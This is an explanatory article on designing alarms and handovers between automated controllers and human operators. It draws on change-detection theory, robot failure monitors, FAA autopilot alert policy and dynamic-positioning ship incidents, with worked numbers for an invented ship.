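1. For each new reading, the program calculates how probable that reading would be after the change and how probable it would be before, and divides the first by the second.
2. It takes the logarithm of the result, which is positive if the reading fits the changed pattern better and negative if it fits the old one better.
3. It adds this number to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
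4. It sounds the alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. The mathematician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, essentially no method can do better than CUSUM in the worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result for the problem. According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), later work showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any false alarm rate. The limit is approximately

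shortest possible delay = ln(γ) / D

Here γ is the average number of readings between false alarms, ln is the natural logarithm, and D is the average evidence that each reading provides after the change. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm in step 2.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as a requirement that the detector collect ln(γ) units of evidence, at D units per reading, before it may sound. The paper applies the limit to detecting when a language model begins to make things up. Each token (a word or piece of a word) supplied about 3.5 units of evidence, so a detector allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens would need at least 1.3 tokens.

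Evidence accumulates more slowly on the ship. Suppose that its computer records the load every ten seconds with random errors of about 5 kN (one standard deviation), and has to detect a sudden increase of 5 kN. If the errors follow a normal distribution, D is half the square of the increase divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 here. The shortest possible average delays are then:

| False alarms | Readings between them (γ) | Shortest delay |
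|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 360 | 118 s |
| One a day | 8,640 | 181 s |
| One a month | 259,200 | 249 s |

Because of the logarithm, a fairly modest extra delay makes false alarms much rarer. Going from one a day to one a month adds 68 seconds to the delay. That is still most of the 90 seconds the operator had, so a designer who wants so few false alarms would have to start detecting earlier. Better measurements help more. If the increase were 10 kN, or the errors half as large, every delay in the table would fall to a quarter.

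Lorden's limit applies to false alarms caused by noise. A CUSUM detector could detect within a few minutes that the wind had begun to rise, but most of the ship's surplus alarms come from winds that really did rise and then eased. A better detector of changes in the load would sound for those winds too. The designer needs a better forecast or a longer wait to avoid these alarms.

### A comparison of robot monitors

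Robotics researchers have measured a similar trade-off in programs that warn when a robot's task is about to fail. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes one with two parts. The first checks the camera image for signs that something is already going wrong. The second predicts the result of the robot's next planned movements and checks that too. The alarm sounds if the output of either part exceeds its limit.

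The team compared ReAP with other monitors on recordings of simulated robot arms handling household objects. One arm used a controller called OpenVLA, and the other used π0. Five of the results are compared below. The team reported the failures caught and the warning times, and the false alarm rates are calculated from its accuracy scores. The figures are averages over several alarm settings and training runs, so the counts aren't whole numbers.

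| Controller and monitor | Failures caught | Average alarm time, as a share of the run | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SAFE-LSTM | 12.3 of 75 | 10.0% before the failure began | 11% |
| OpenVLA, ReAP | 60.9 of 75 | 8.1% before | 27% |
| OpenVLA, FIPER | 51.3 of 75 | 48.7% after | 7% |
| π0, Diff-DAgger | 59.4 of 60 | 12.0% before | 93% |
| π0, ReAP | 46.6 of 60 | 4.5% before | 5% |

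SAFE-LSTM gave the longest average warning on the OpenVLA arm, but the average includes only the failures it caught. It missed about 63 of the 75 failures and caught 49 fewer than ReAP. Its average warning was about 10 frames longer than ReAP's, in failed runs that lasted 535 frames. SAFE-LSTM's average varied so much between training runs that this difference may be due to chance.

On the π0 arm, Diff-DAgger caught almost every failure early because it raised an alarm in almost every run, including 93 percent of the successful ones, so an operator could learn little from its alarms. FIPER raised few false alarms on the OpenVLA arm, but its alarms typically came long after the failure had begun. ReAP is the best compromise in this group, though on the OpenVLA arm it still raised false alarms in about a quarter of successful runs.

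We can't tell from these results whether the warnings came early enough to help. Liu and colleagues measured time to the start of the failure, but an AI model estimated that start from images, and it may come before or after the point of no return. In their tests with real robots, they recorded the alarms but didn't let them change what the robot did.

For a safety alarm, the share of all failures that come with enough warning to act on is a more useful figure than the average warning time. Chahine and colleagues measured this share for their simulated car.

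### Deadbands, delay timers and staged alerts

Most industrial alarms are much simpler than these monitors. They compare a reading with a limit, and engineers adjust when the alarm turns on and off. The International Society of Automation's guidance on alarm design (ISA, 2024) treats deadbands and delay times as basic settings that help reduce nuisance alarms.

A *deadband* uses two limits, a higher one for turning the alarm on and a lower one for turning it off. If the ship's alarm turned on at 60 percent thrust and turned off at 50, gusts that moved the thrust between 58 and 62 percent would trigger it once instead of every few seconds.

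Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, list deadbands among the techniques that can delay an alarm, but by their formula a deadband adds no delay unless the designer raises the upper limit to make room for it. Turning the ship's alarm on at 65 percent and off at 60 would leave the person 52 seconds instead of 90. A deadband can also hide a second emergency. If the thrust falls to 52 percent and then climbs towards saturation, no new alarm sounds because the first is still on. Industrial software can repeat an alarm that stays on, using a setting that the OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* calls the re-alarm time.

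A *delay timer*, which many consequence analysis programs have, sounds the alarm only after the reading has stayed beyond the limit for a set time or for several readings in a row. The OPC Foundation gives the example of an electric motor, which normally draws a large current for a moment when it starts. With a timer, this brief surge doesn't set off the alarm, but a sustained high current, which is a problem, does.

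Adnan and colleagues calculated the average delay between the start of a fault and its alarm. If each reading during a fault has an 80 percent chance of exceeding the limit, a plain alarm is late by a quarter of a reading on average. With a timer that requires three in a row, the delay rises to about 3.8 readings. The timer also makes false alarms less likely. If a normal reading has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit, the chance that three particular readings in a row all do so is 1 in 8,000.

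At one reading every ten seconds, the timer would take 38 of the ship operator's 90 seconds. The benefit would probably be smaller than calculated, because the calculation assumes successive readings are independent, while a gust can push several in a row over the limit. A timer is also a poor choice when a brief load can do the damage. The wave that blacked out the drilling rig at 45 percent generator load could easily have passed before a 30-second timer ran out.

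*Staged alerts* use an early limit for a mild alert and a later one for an urgent alarm. Responding to the early alert takes little effort, such as going to the console, so people may tolerate it even if it is usually unnecessary. On the ship, a first alert at 47 percent thrust would give a master three minutes to reach the bridge before the alarm at 70 percent. That alarm leaves only 16 seconds to start the turn, so without the first alert the master would arrive far too late.

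This arrangement depends on the master going to the bridge at the first alert. If the master learns from needless trips to wait for the second alert, the lead time shrinks to 16 seconds. Adding a stage does not change the point of no return, so the designer still has to show that somebody who responds to the first alert will be ready in time.

### Guaranteed notice

A designer can also start from the time a person needs and work backwards. Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (2014), describe software that builds a controller together with its alarm, and guarantees at least *T* steps between the alarm and any unsafe state. It works on a simplified model in which the machine and its surroundings take turns to move:

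1. The designer describes the possible states, the moves that the machine and its surroundings can make, and the rules that the machine must obey.
2. The software looks for a controller that obeys the rules whatever the surroundings do. If it finds one, the machine doesn't need a person.
3. Otherwise, it works out how the surroundings could force the machine to break a rule, and draws these moves as a map of paths leading to failure.
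4. It sets aside every state from which a failure could be fewer than *T* steps away.
5. In the rest of the map, it selects a set of moves that together cut off every path to failure. The alarm sounds when the surroundings make one of these moves.

Step 4 allows for the takeover time by setting the alarm well inside the recoverable set. Many sets of moves could satisfy step 5, and the software chooses the one with the lowest total penalty. A handover far from danger gets a higher penalty because the person would then have to stay in control for longer.

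The controller must also keep the machine safe for *T* − 1 steps after the alarm, while the person takes over. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) contrasts this approach with a *shield*, a program that corrects a controller's bad outputs immediately, without waiting for a person.

Li and colleagues tried the method on a very small problem, in which a car has to keep another car in view on a road divided into ten squares while a third car may cut in between them. No controller could guarantee keeping the other car in view. With *T* set to one step, the shortest possible notice, the software found three combinations of moves by the other two cars that should trigger an alarm. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the machine never starts within *T* steps of a failure.

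Takeover times have no clear maximum, so any *T* will be too short for somebody. A larger *T* makes the alarm sound earlier and more often.

Like the proofs in robust control, the guarantee holds only while its assumptions about the environment are true. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues warn in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) that automatically built controllers can behave arbitrarily once an assumption fails. In their example, software proved correct when fewer than 100 aircraft arrive at once could stop serving any aircraft when 100 do, without violating its specification.

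For the ship, the critical assumption is how fast the wind can rise. If it never rises by more than 1 m/s per minute, an alarm at 15 m/s gives the crew at least two minutes before the point of no return. A squall that added 4 m/s in one minute would carry the ship past that point sooner. The designer could allow for a sustained rise of 3 m/s per minute, but the crew would then have to start the turn by 11 m/s, and the alarm would have to sound at 5 m/s, a gentle breeze in which the ship uses about 6 percent of its thrust.

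## What should the alarm say, and how should control change hands?

Even a timely alarm can leave the operator unsure what is wrong, or in control of a ship whose thrust has just dropped to zero. Aviation guidance covers both problems in some detail, starting from the principle that pilots should get a warning before the autopilot disengages.

### A warning before the autopilot lets go

U.S. regulators used to certify autopilots as conveniences that reduced pilots' work but not their responsibility. They assumed that pilots would notice trouble from the way the aircraft moved or sounded. The Federal Aviation Administration abandoned that assumption in February 2001, in policy statement ANM-99-01, *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*.

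One reason was an incident that the NTSB began investigating in 1991. The crew of an airliner at 31,000 feet saw failure lights on the navigation system, checked their instruments and found the aircraft in a steep bank. The aircraft lost nearly 10,000 feet before they recovered it. Investigators found that an autopilot failure could roll an aircraft so slowly that the crew would barely feel it. The other reason was ice, which can use up an autopilot's control authority without the pilots feeling any change.

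The policy calls for a sound and a visual caution when continuing to use the autopilot could become unsafe, or when taking over could require exceptional skill. Triggers can include an autopilot near the limit of its authority, an aircraft out of trim, and unusually low speed. Whenever possible, the pilots should have enough time to put their hands on the controls and correct the problem.

The FAA developed this into paragraph 45.d, "Bark before Bite", of its advisory circular AC 25.1329-1C, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014). The paragraph recommends considering an alert when the autopilot holds a *sustained command*, meaning it keeps pushing a control in one direction.

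If more ice forms on the left wing than on the right, the aircraft tends to roll left, so the autopilot holds the ailerons over to the right to keep it level. If the autopilot then disengages, its motor releases the ailerons, they move back towards neutral, and the aircraft rolls left. The same can happen in pitch. Normally the automatic trim takes over any lasting load on the elevator, the surface that raises and lowers the nose. If the trim fails, the autopilot's motor has to carry that load, and the nose moves abruptly when the motor releases the elevator.

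For this reason, the FAA prefers the autopilot to stay engaged while the aircraft is out of trim. If the autopilot is designed to disconnect automatically, the alert should come early enough for the pilots to recognise the problem and disconnect it themselves. That way, they choose when to take over and already have their hands on the controls.

An alert can follow this principle and still come too late. The 2001 policy gives 1.2 times the stall speed as an example of a low-speed limit. The Comair aircraft's manual gave a stall speed of about 115 knots, so its limit would have been 138 knots. The iced-up aircraft went out of control at roughly that speed.

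Five commenters responded to the draft policy, and most of their objections reflected the concerns of autopilot builders. Several pointed out that some faults require immediate disconnection, and that keeping a faulty autopilot engaged to give a warning would prolong the danger. The FAA agreed, so a failed motor or computer fault may still disconnect the autopilot without prior warning, and the early alert applies only to conditions that build up or persist.

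The same commenters warned of nuisance alerts, because some of the proposed triggers lie within the range of normal flight. The FAA accepted that designers would have to choose the thresholds carefully, but did not say how many unnecessary alerts would be acceptable.

One commenter feared that pilots would rely on the alert and watch the autopilot less. The FAA replied that the alert supplemented a vigilant crew, as existing terrain warnings do, and that pilots had missed the natural cues in several serious accidents. That is a good argument for having an alert, but it leaves open whether pilots would become less watchful.

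### What the message has to contain

A person who has to act on an alarm needs to know what is loading the system, how much margin is left, how long it will last, what they can do and who has control now. On the invented ship in the rising wind, an alarm at 60 percent thrust could give all of this in a few lines:

| Question | Message at 5 minutes 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| What is the load? | Wind on the side, 15.5 m/s, rising by 1 m/s per minute |
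| How much margin is left? | 40% of thrust |
| How long will it last? | Start the turn within 1 min 30 s; full thrust in 4 min 30 s |
| What can you do? | Turn the bow into the wind (takes 3 min) |
| Who has control? | Automatic positioning |

The message needs both times, because an operator who saw only the four and a half minutes to full thrust might reasonably spend two minutes checking the forecast, and would then start the turn too late.

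In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe proposes a similar screen for a remote operator who has been busy with other ships. It opens automatically when an alarm sounds and shows the situation, the ship's interpretation of it, and simple tools for intervening. It also states what the ship will do if the operator does nothing, and counts down to that action. The operator can choose another action with a click, or press a button and take the joystick.

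The ship may already be carrying out its preferred action while the operator reads the alarm. This saves time if the operator is slow or the radio link fails, and it keeps the ship from handing control to someone who isn't ready.

Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, adds the weather at the ship, including wind, current, waves and visibility. In a sketch of the screen, an orange border marks a warning that requires no manual action. An icon shows another ship approaching from the port bow, as it would look from the bridge.

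An alarm message should include what the machine is about to do, as the near-grounding of the cruise ship Viking Sky shows. On 23 March 2019, the ship was off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people aboard. Between five and nine in the morning, its four diesel generators raised 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in winds of 22 to 25 m/s, the generators shut down automatically to prevent damage. The ship lost all propulsion and drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restored power.

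Porathe presumes the crew did not realise that the oil warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown. On this view, a better system would have told them and offered to delay the shutdown, since sheltered water was only about half an hour away. Porathe reconstructed the accident before investigators published their final report, so this account is plausible but not an official finding.

All of these proposals need the machine to diagnose the problem correctly. If it mistakes a failed thruster for a rising wind, a clear message will mislead the operator. Porathe acknowledges this difficulty. The 2021 version of the screen was also based only on desk research, without interviews or tests with operators, so no one has measured how much time it would save.

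### Colours with agreed actions

Dynamic positioning crews avoid some of this diagnosis by agreeing in advance what they will do at each limit. According to IMCA's *ASOG*, the table of limits for a job should cover the operation, the environment and the equipment. Everyone with a stake in the work signs it, so that the console operators can make clear decisions. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Well-specific guidelines adopted for dynamic positioning* traces limits for individual wells back to British government guidance from 1982.

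The Marine Technology Society's example for a drilling rig has four levels:

| Status | Agreed action |
|---|---|
| Green | Continue normal work |
| Advisory | Inform the others and assess the risk |
| Yellow | Halt work and prepare to disconnect from the well |
| Red | Start the emergency disconnection |

The red limit depends on how long disconnection takes. The Society wants crews to measure this in trials, and to add ten seconds if they measured it at the surface. If a surface test took 45 seconds, the crew would plan for 55. A rig drifting at 0.7 knots, like the drilling vessel in the earlier case, moves about 20 m in that time. The red circle must therefore be at least 20 m inside the distance at which the pipe would be damaged, and further inside if the rig is speeding up.

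The colours also apply to risks that the crew creates. Under a revision recorded in the Marine Technology Society's *DP Operations Guidance Part 2 Appendix 2*, construction ships should go to yellow before they bring equipment back into use after a fault.

People may still have to decide which colour applies. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Drill Down, Issue #8* describes a rig that was already at blue, its advisory status, because of the risk of the operation. The sustained wind built to 40 knots, and a few minutes later to 55, which nearly doubled the load because wind force grows with the square of wind speed. The leaders then met on the bridge, moved to yellow, started all the generators and stopped cementing the well. A numerical wind limit agreed beforehand would have let the operator change the status without a meeting.

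### Twelve alarms for one fault

In a drive-off, by contrast, the console can produce a stream of separate messages. Fiander describes a simulation in which a shuttle tanker's main propeller failed to full thrust ahead while the tanker was loading oil behind a production vessel. The console raised 12 related alarms in the 2 minutes and 44 seconds between the failure and the collision. This is an *alarm flood*, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can understand and deal with them.

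Operators have far less than 2 minutes and 44 seconds to respond. In five real drive-offs that began with the vessels 70 to 80 m apart, the operators who acted after 30 and about 40 seconds avoided a collision, while those who took 50, 80 and 100 seconds did not (data collected by Vinnem and Liyanage, reproduced by Fiander). In simulations, the first alarm came 9 to 12 seconds after the failure, which would leave about half a minute to act. If the 12 alarms had been evenly spaced, the operator would have seen about three by 40 seconds, and the other nine would probably have come too late.

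In that half-minute, the operator has to work out whether the movement is abnormal, whether the thruster reading is genuine, which way the ship is moving and how far away the other vessel is. Each alarm may be accurate and still provide only part of the information needed to settle one of these questions.

Position limits would not have solved the problem. In another of Fiander's simulations, the tanker took 106 seconds to reach the inner limit of its permitted area. Fiander, who knew about the fault in advance, waited until then to act and only narrowly missed the production vessel. A warning colour based on position works for a slow drift but comes too late for a drive-off. Some tankers have a single drive-off alarm in the centre of the screen. This is better, though the alarm has also sounded when a position sensor's reading jumped and the ship was not driving off.

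Operators report similar problems in practice. For *Alarm Handling Onboard Vessels Operating in DP Mode*, Nepal and Gudmestad surveyed 45 positioning operators and simulator instructors. They found that one deviation could set off alarms in every connected system. About 62 percent of participants said it was impractical or impossible to prioritise alarms for critical operations. In an interview, they also heard that crews turned alarms down when clients were aboard. The sample was small, but the complaint about alarms is consistent with an accident in June 2019, when the supply ship Sjoborg lost power to two of its three bow thrusters and hit the Statfjord A platform. The ship's many alarms showed the effects of the problem but did not indicate a cause.

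A designer can reduce an alarm flood by grouping the alarms that follow from one fault under a single message and keeping the details on a second screen. The FAA warned that several alerts "rippling" from the same condition could mask the one that matters, but grouping them badly could mask it too.

### Matching the controls

What happens in the first few seconds after a person takes over depends on what the controls do at the moment of transfer. Fiander describes a supply ship that lost one of its two stern thrusters but held its position. The crew suspended the work, and the operator switched from automatic to manual control to leave. The ship then lost position and lightly touched the platform.

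IMCA's reviewers concluded that the ship could have moved away safely under automatic control. It is unclear exactly what went wrong, but switching out of automatic control set the thruster orders to zero. The operator may also have applied too little thrust, pushed a lever the wrong way, or used a console that was not in control.

On the hypothetical ship, the computer is using 120 kN of thrust against the wind when the alarm sounds at 60 percent. If the joystick starts at zero, the wind accelerates the 5,000-tonne ship at 0.024 m/s². After 20 seconds the ship has moved nearly 5 m, close to the Marine Technology Society's example limit for stopping work.

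Engineers avoid this with *bumpless transfer*. Before the switch, the manual control takes on the autonomous controller's current output, so the joystick starts at 120 kN and the operator's movements add to or subtract from that value. The thrust stays the same until the operator deliberately changes it.

Aircraft need the same continuity. The FAA wants pilots to feel no jolt when automatic control disengages in normal conditions. In rare conditions or after failures, it allows a larger disturbance if a pilot can handle it without exceptional skill or strength.

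A designer can also transfer control gradually, reducing the machine's share of control over several seconds while increasing the person's. If the joystick on the invented ship started at zero, an instant switch would move the ship 1.2 m in the first ten seconds, while a steady ten-second fade would move it 0.4 m. But halfway through the fade, an operator who needed full thrust would get only half of it. Bumpless transfer removes the jolt without this delay, so it is usually the better choice when time is short.

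Sharing control can also hide a conflict between the person and the machine. The FAA wants an autopilot to disconnect when a pilot pushes hard against it, and gives 25 pounds of force as a suitable level on some aircraft. If the pilot pushes more gently for a long time, the automatic trim may work against them and leave the aircraft badly out of trim when the autopilot disconnects. The FAA's circular therefore requires designers to ensure that a sustained push below the disconnection force creates no hazard.

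### Accepting control

During a handover, it must also be clear whether the operator or the autopilot is steering. In June 2009, the captain of the well-stimulation ship Big Orange XVIII switched on the autopilot to take a phone call while inside the 500 m safety zone around a group of North Sea platforms. According to Nepal and Gudmestad, the captain then could not work out why the ship was not responding to the controls, and tried everything except switching off the autopilot. The ship hit an installation at 9.7 knots.

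U.S. aviation rules require the aircraft to show each pilot which mode is active, and the position of a switch is not an acceptable way to show it. Because pilots sometimes miss such displays when they are busy, the FAA recommends an additional alert where missing a mode change would be dangerous. The equivalent on a ship is a display at every console showing which console has control, and a deliberate action to accept control, such as pressing Porathe's joystick button.

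Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, model the acceptance of control mathematically. If the machine requests a handover and the person does nothing, the machine keeps control. The person can take control without being asked, but can return it only if the machine is ready to accept.

Their model charges a cost for every switch, because taking over demands attention and carries some risk. The person should override the machine when

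expected saving from human control > cost of taking over / *p*

where *p* is the probability that the person actually carries out an override. With a cost of 10 units and a *p* of 0.8, the saving must exceed 12.5 units. If the person is tired and *p* falls to 0.4, it must exceed 25. Control returns to the machine only when machine control would save more than the switching costs of both sides together. Small changes in the situation therefore don't move control back and forth.

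The team tested the model on a simulated drone holding its altitude and has not yet measured *p* in real operators, so the numbers are less useful than the rules about who may take or refuse control.

### Separate limits for giving and returning control

Without a gap between the two limits, control can pass back and forth repeatedly, much as an alarm without a deadband keeps switching on and off. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, measured this with a two-armed robot that a learned controller and a human operator took turns controlling.

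Tang and Zhi's monitor checks whether the camera images resemble those from successful runs, and whether the robot's next planned movements resemble movements that worked in those scenes. The operator takes control after two failed checks in a row. While the operator steers, the controller keeps proposing movements, which the robot doesn't carry out, and it regains control after two passed checks in a row. Tang and Zhi set stricter limits for returning control than for calling the operator, so that about 30 percent of readings from good runs would fail each test, compared with 5 percent.

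The operator moves a pair of "leader" arms, which the robot's arms copy. Under automatic control, the leader arms follow the same commands as the robot. They are therefore already in the right position when the operator takes over, which makes this a physical form of bumpless transfer.

Tang and Zhi compared monitors on a box-opening task, moving the box by 5 cm in ten runs and leaving it alone in ten others. AutoIntervene called the operator once in each disturbed run, returned control correctly every time, and never interrupted a normal run. RND-DAgger, which used the same limit for calling the operator and returning control, made about 50 calls in the ten disturbed runs, of which only eight were valid. It also interrupted nine of the ten normal runs. Making it wait longer before returning control did not reduce unnecessary calls.

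Checking the controller's intended actions mattered most when returning control to it. When Tang and Zhi removed that check and relied on the images alone, only five of nine returns were correct, because the scene could look normal again before the controller was ready to act correctly.

The difference between the monitors is too large to be chance, though twenty runs of one task are too few to show that AutoIntervene never fails. People are not necessarily better than the monitor at choosing when to take over and let go. Across seven tasks, operators who made that choice themselves spent an average of 180 seconds in control during two rounds of training, compared with 123 seconds when the monitor decided. Robots trained with the monitor also succeeded more often afterwards, in 80 percent of attempts compared with 69 percent.

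### After control goes back to the machine

A machine that gets control back may start from outdated information. On the invented ship, integrator windup can also happen while a person steers. If the computer kept adding up its position error while an operator held the ship 20 m from its set position for a minute, the total would grow by 1,200 kN, six times what the thrusters can deliver. Before the computer takes over again, it has to reset its total to match the thrust in use, and the operator has to confirm which position it should hold.

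Learned controllers with a memory have a similar problem that is harder to correct. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated drone crossing an area with ten other aircraft. The drone's sensor data was patchy, so its controller relied on its memory of where the other aircraft had been. The study ran each scenario with and without a temporary override and compared the two flights.

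One long override did more harm than several shorter ones. With a single two-second override, the interrupted flight failed to reach the destination and the uninterrupted one succeeded in 48 percent of the flight pairs. The figure was 30 percent with four half-second overrides and about 35 percent with three one-second overrides, even though the three lasted longer in total than the single override. Short periods back in control seem to let the controller update its memory before it has drifted too far.

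Part of the harm came from the override leaving the drone in a different place. To isolate the effect of the changed memory, the team copied the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted one without moving the drone, and the collision rate rose by 4.6 percent. The changed memory led to different commands, which altered the drone's next observations and kept its memory different from what it would have been without the interruption. Wiping the memory when control returned to the drone made collisions more frequent, because it also erased useful information about the traffic.

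A better remedy was to give the controller, at every step, its last proposed action and whether someone had overridden it. With the best of three designs that used this information, collisions after the controller regained control fell by 74 percent and failed missions fell by 69 percent. The standard controller had also been trained with overrides, so that training alone did not produce these reductions.

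The team also had a human operator override the controller in 40 flights for each design. With the standard controller, the overridden flight failed and the matching uninterrupted flight succeeded in about 65 percent of all pairs, compared with 21 to 25 percent for the new designs. Only one person took part, and the drone flew in two dimensions at constant speed, so the figures could be quite different for real aircraft.

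## What is an alarm worth when the plan cannot be changed?

An alarm improves the outcome only if a person or some part of the machine does something different in response. If only one action is possible, the expected outcome is the same with or without the alarm, however early it sounds.

### One possible action

In decision theory, the value of a warning is the difference between two averages. Let *a* be an action, *U*(*a*) the value of what happens after it, and E the average over everything that might happen:

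best result without the alarm = max over *a* of E[*U*(*a*)]

best result with the alarm = E[max over *a* of E[*U*(*a*) | signal]]

In the first line, the crew chooses one action for all conditions. In the second, they choose the best action for each signal, alarm or silence, and the outer E averages over the signals. The second result can't be worse than the first, because the crew could always ignore the alarm. With only one possible action, "max" has no effect in either line, so the second line is an average of averages, which equals the first.

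The invented ship in the rising wind shows the same thing in numbers. Suppose it does 1,000 jobs upwind of a platform. In 100 of them the thrust passes 60 percent and the alarm sounds. In 10 of those the thrusters go on to saturate, and the ship hits the platform unless the crew has turned its bow into the wind. A turn costs one unit of lost work, a collision costs 200 units, and the crew has no other sign of the rising wind. The total costs are then:

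| | Without the alarm | With the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Crew may turn the ship | 1,000 | 100 |
| Heading locked | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Without the alarm, the crew's best policy is to turn the ship on every job as a precaution. The alarm lets them turn only on the 100 jobs where it sounds, which saves 900 units. If the heading is locked, ten collisions happen with or without the alarm. An alarm still raises the crew's estimate of the chance of a collision from 1 to 10 percent, and silence lowers it to zero, but they can't use the information. Even a perfect forecast the evening before would not help if the job had to go ahead.

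An alarm that sounds after the point of no return, such as the one at 80 percent thrust, has the same problem. Locking the heading moves that point earlier, to when the crew committed the ship to the job.

The argument holds only if it counts every action that anyone who hears the alarm could take, not just ways of steering.

### Three kinds of fixed plan

On most positioning ships, the operator is allowed to change the plan, although the computer is not. An alarm can then prevent the accident if it leaves the operator enough time to take over and act. A handover adds no thrust, so the benefit comes from the operator's extra options.

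In other jobs neither the computer nor the crew can change the plan, but people can still get out of the way. Suppose that the invented ship's heading is locked and the platform is 30 m downwind. By the earlier drift formula, the ship reaches the platform about 2 minutes and 19 seconds after saturation, at 12:19. If clearing people from the exposed areas takes four minutes, the order must come by 8:19. Releasing a hose with a quick-release coupling might take only 20 seconds. The time left to start each action is:

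| Alarm | Turn the ship, if allowed (3 min) | Clear the area (4 min) | Release the hose (20 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% thrust, at 5:30 | 90 s | 169 s | 389 s |
| 80% thrust, at 7:53 | too late | 26 s | 246 s |
| 3 m off position, at 11:05 | too late | too late | 54 s |

Once the thrusters are saturated, an alarm is too late to keep the ship in position, but it may still save people if it comes before the ship hits the platform. Such an alarm reduces injuries and spills but not the number of collisions. Similarly, emergency disconnection on a drilling rig protects the well, although the rig may continue to drift.

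In the last case, nobody can change the plan, and there is nobody and nothing to move. An uncrewed ship that has lost its radio link and has no prepared fallback comes close to this. Its alarm is worth nothing to it, even if it sounds a day before the thrusters saturate. An automatic fallback would make the alarm useful, because the ship could then switch to another action without a person. The alarm also has some value if somebody ashore can warn other ships to keep clear, so this case is probably rarer than it seems.

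Even in this case, an alarm can help with later runs. After seeing the record, the owner may repair a weak thruster or lower the weather limit, and investigators may be able to tell what happened. Suppose the invented ship's owner stops locking the heading after reviewing the records from the first 100 jobs. The other 900 jobs would then cost about 90 units instead of 1,800. But the alarm would not have prevented the cost of the first 100 jobs, which is about 200 units, or one collision.

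A silent log would have been just as useful for this purpose, even if nobody read it until the next morning. The Comair aircraft's flight recorder preserved the whole three-minute loss of speed for investigators without alerting anybody. The benefit to later runs is a good reason to record alarms, but it doesn't protect the people on the present one.

### What alarms were worth to simulated robots

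The earlier comparison of robot monitors left open whether acting on an alarm would have saved the task. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this by replaying the same moment with different actions:

1. A simulated robot arm attempts a task while the software saves the complete state of the simulator and the controller every 8 or 10 steps.
2. The software restores a saved state and runs the task on from there several times, with small random disturbances to the arm. In some of these branches the controller simply continues. In others it first carries out a scripted recovery.
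3. The results give a cautious estimate of the chance of finishing within the time left.
4. The *recoverability horizon* is the last saved state from which at least one available action has an even chance of success or better.

In the scripted recovery, the arm first freezes. If it was holding something, it lowers and opens its gripper. It then pulls back, and the controller tries again. The team tested two controllers, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which are AI models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Of the 1,562 original runs, 262 failed, and the team ran 128,340 branches.

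The main test used 481 altered versions of a set of object-handling tasks, of which OpenVLA-OFT failed 66. Of these failures, 14 had a recoverable state if the controller could only continue, rising to 34 when the scripted recovery was also available. Among the 13 failures that had a horizon under both actions, the script typically moved it 40 steps later, in runs limited to 220 steps.

An alarm can help only when some other action works better than continuing, which the controller would have done anyway. Even the 14 recoveries therefore overstate what an alarm could have achieved with continuing as the only option. Those recoveries seem to have depended on the random disturbances. When the team removed the disturbances, continuing did not succeed from any saved state in the 61 failures they could replay exactly, while the script still gave a recoverable state in 31 of them.

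An alternative action is not always better. π0.5 failed 55 tasks, and 25 of those failures had a recoverable state under each action, but the typical horizon came earlier with the script, at step 70 instead of 90. When the team weakened OpenVLA-OFT with extra noise, the script lowered the number of failures with a recoverable state from 51 to 41 of 87.

The point of no return was also less clear-cut than on the invented ship. The team re-examined 20 failures with 32 branches at every saved state. In eight of the failures, the chance of recovery with the script fell and later rose again. A single deadline is therefore a simplification for some tasks, because an object that is out of reach might roll back within reach.

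### How many false alarms a robot can afford

An alarm that comes in time can still cost more than it saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this for a robot that stops at every alarm, resets and starts again. The cost of one reset is the unit, and a typical successful run costs a tenth of that in time. Stopping breaks even with never intervening when the share of successful runs with a false alarm equals

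*p* / (1 − *p*) × *d* × *c* × (*T* − *t*) / (Δ + *C*)

Here *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* is the share of failures the monitor catches, and *c* is the cost of one time step. *T* is the length of a failed run and *t* is the average time of the alarm in those failures. Δ is the cost of a needless reset, minus the running time it cuts short. *C* is the average cost of completing a task from a fresh start without intervening.

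OpenVLA-OFT failed in about 137 of every 1,000 runs. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so an alarm saves only time. A perfect detector that stopped every failing run at its first step would save 220 steps each time. That is worth 0.23 of a reset, or about 31 resets per 1,000 runs. A needless reset wastes the equivalent of up to 1.3 resets, one for the reset itself and 0.3 for repeating the task. At 1.3 each, needless resets in about 24 of the 863 successful runs, or 2.8 percent, would cancel the whole saving.

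The exact limit depends on when the false alarms sound and how long those runs would have lasted. Across both controllers it was between 2.0 and 3.3 percent. A real monitor can afford fewer, because it misses some failures and catches others late. The team tested one that sounds when the robot's hand has barely moved for some time:

| Controller | Limit for a perfect detector | Limit for this monitor | Its actual false alarm rate |
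|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 to 3.3% | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.0 to 2.4% | 0.45% | 7.0% |

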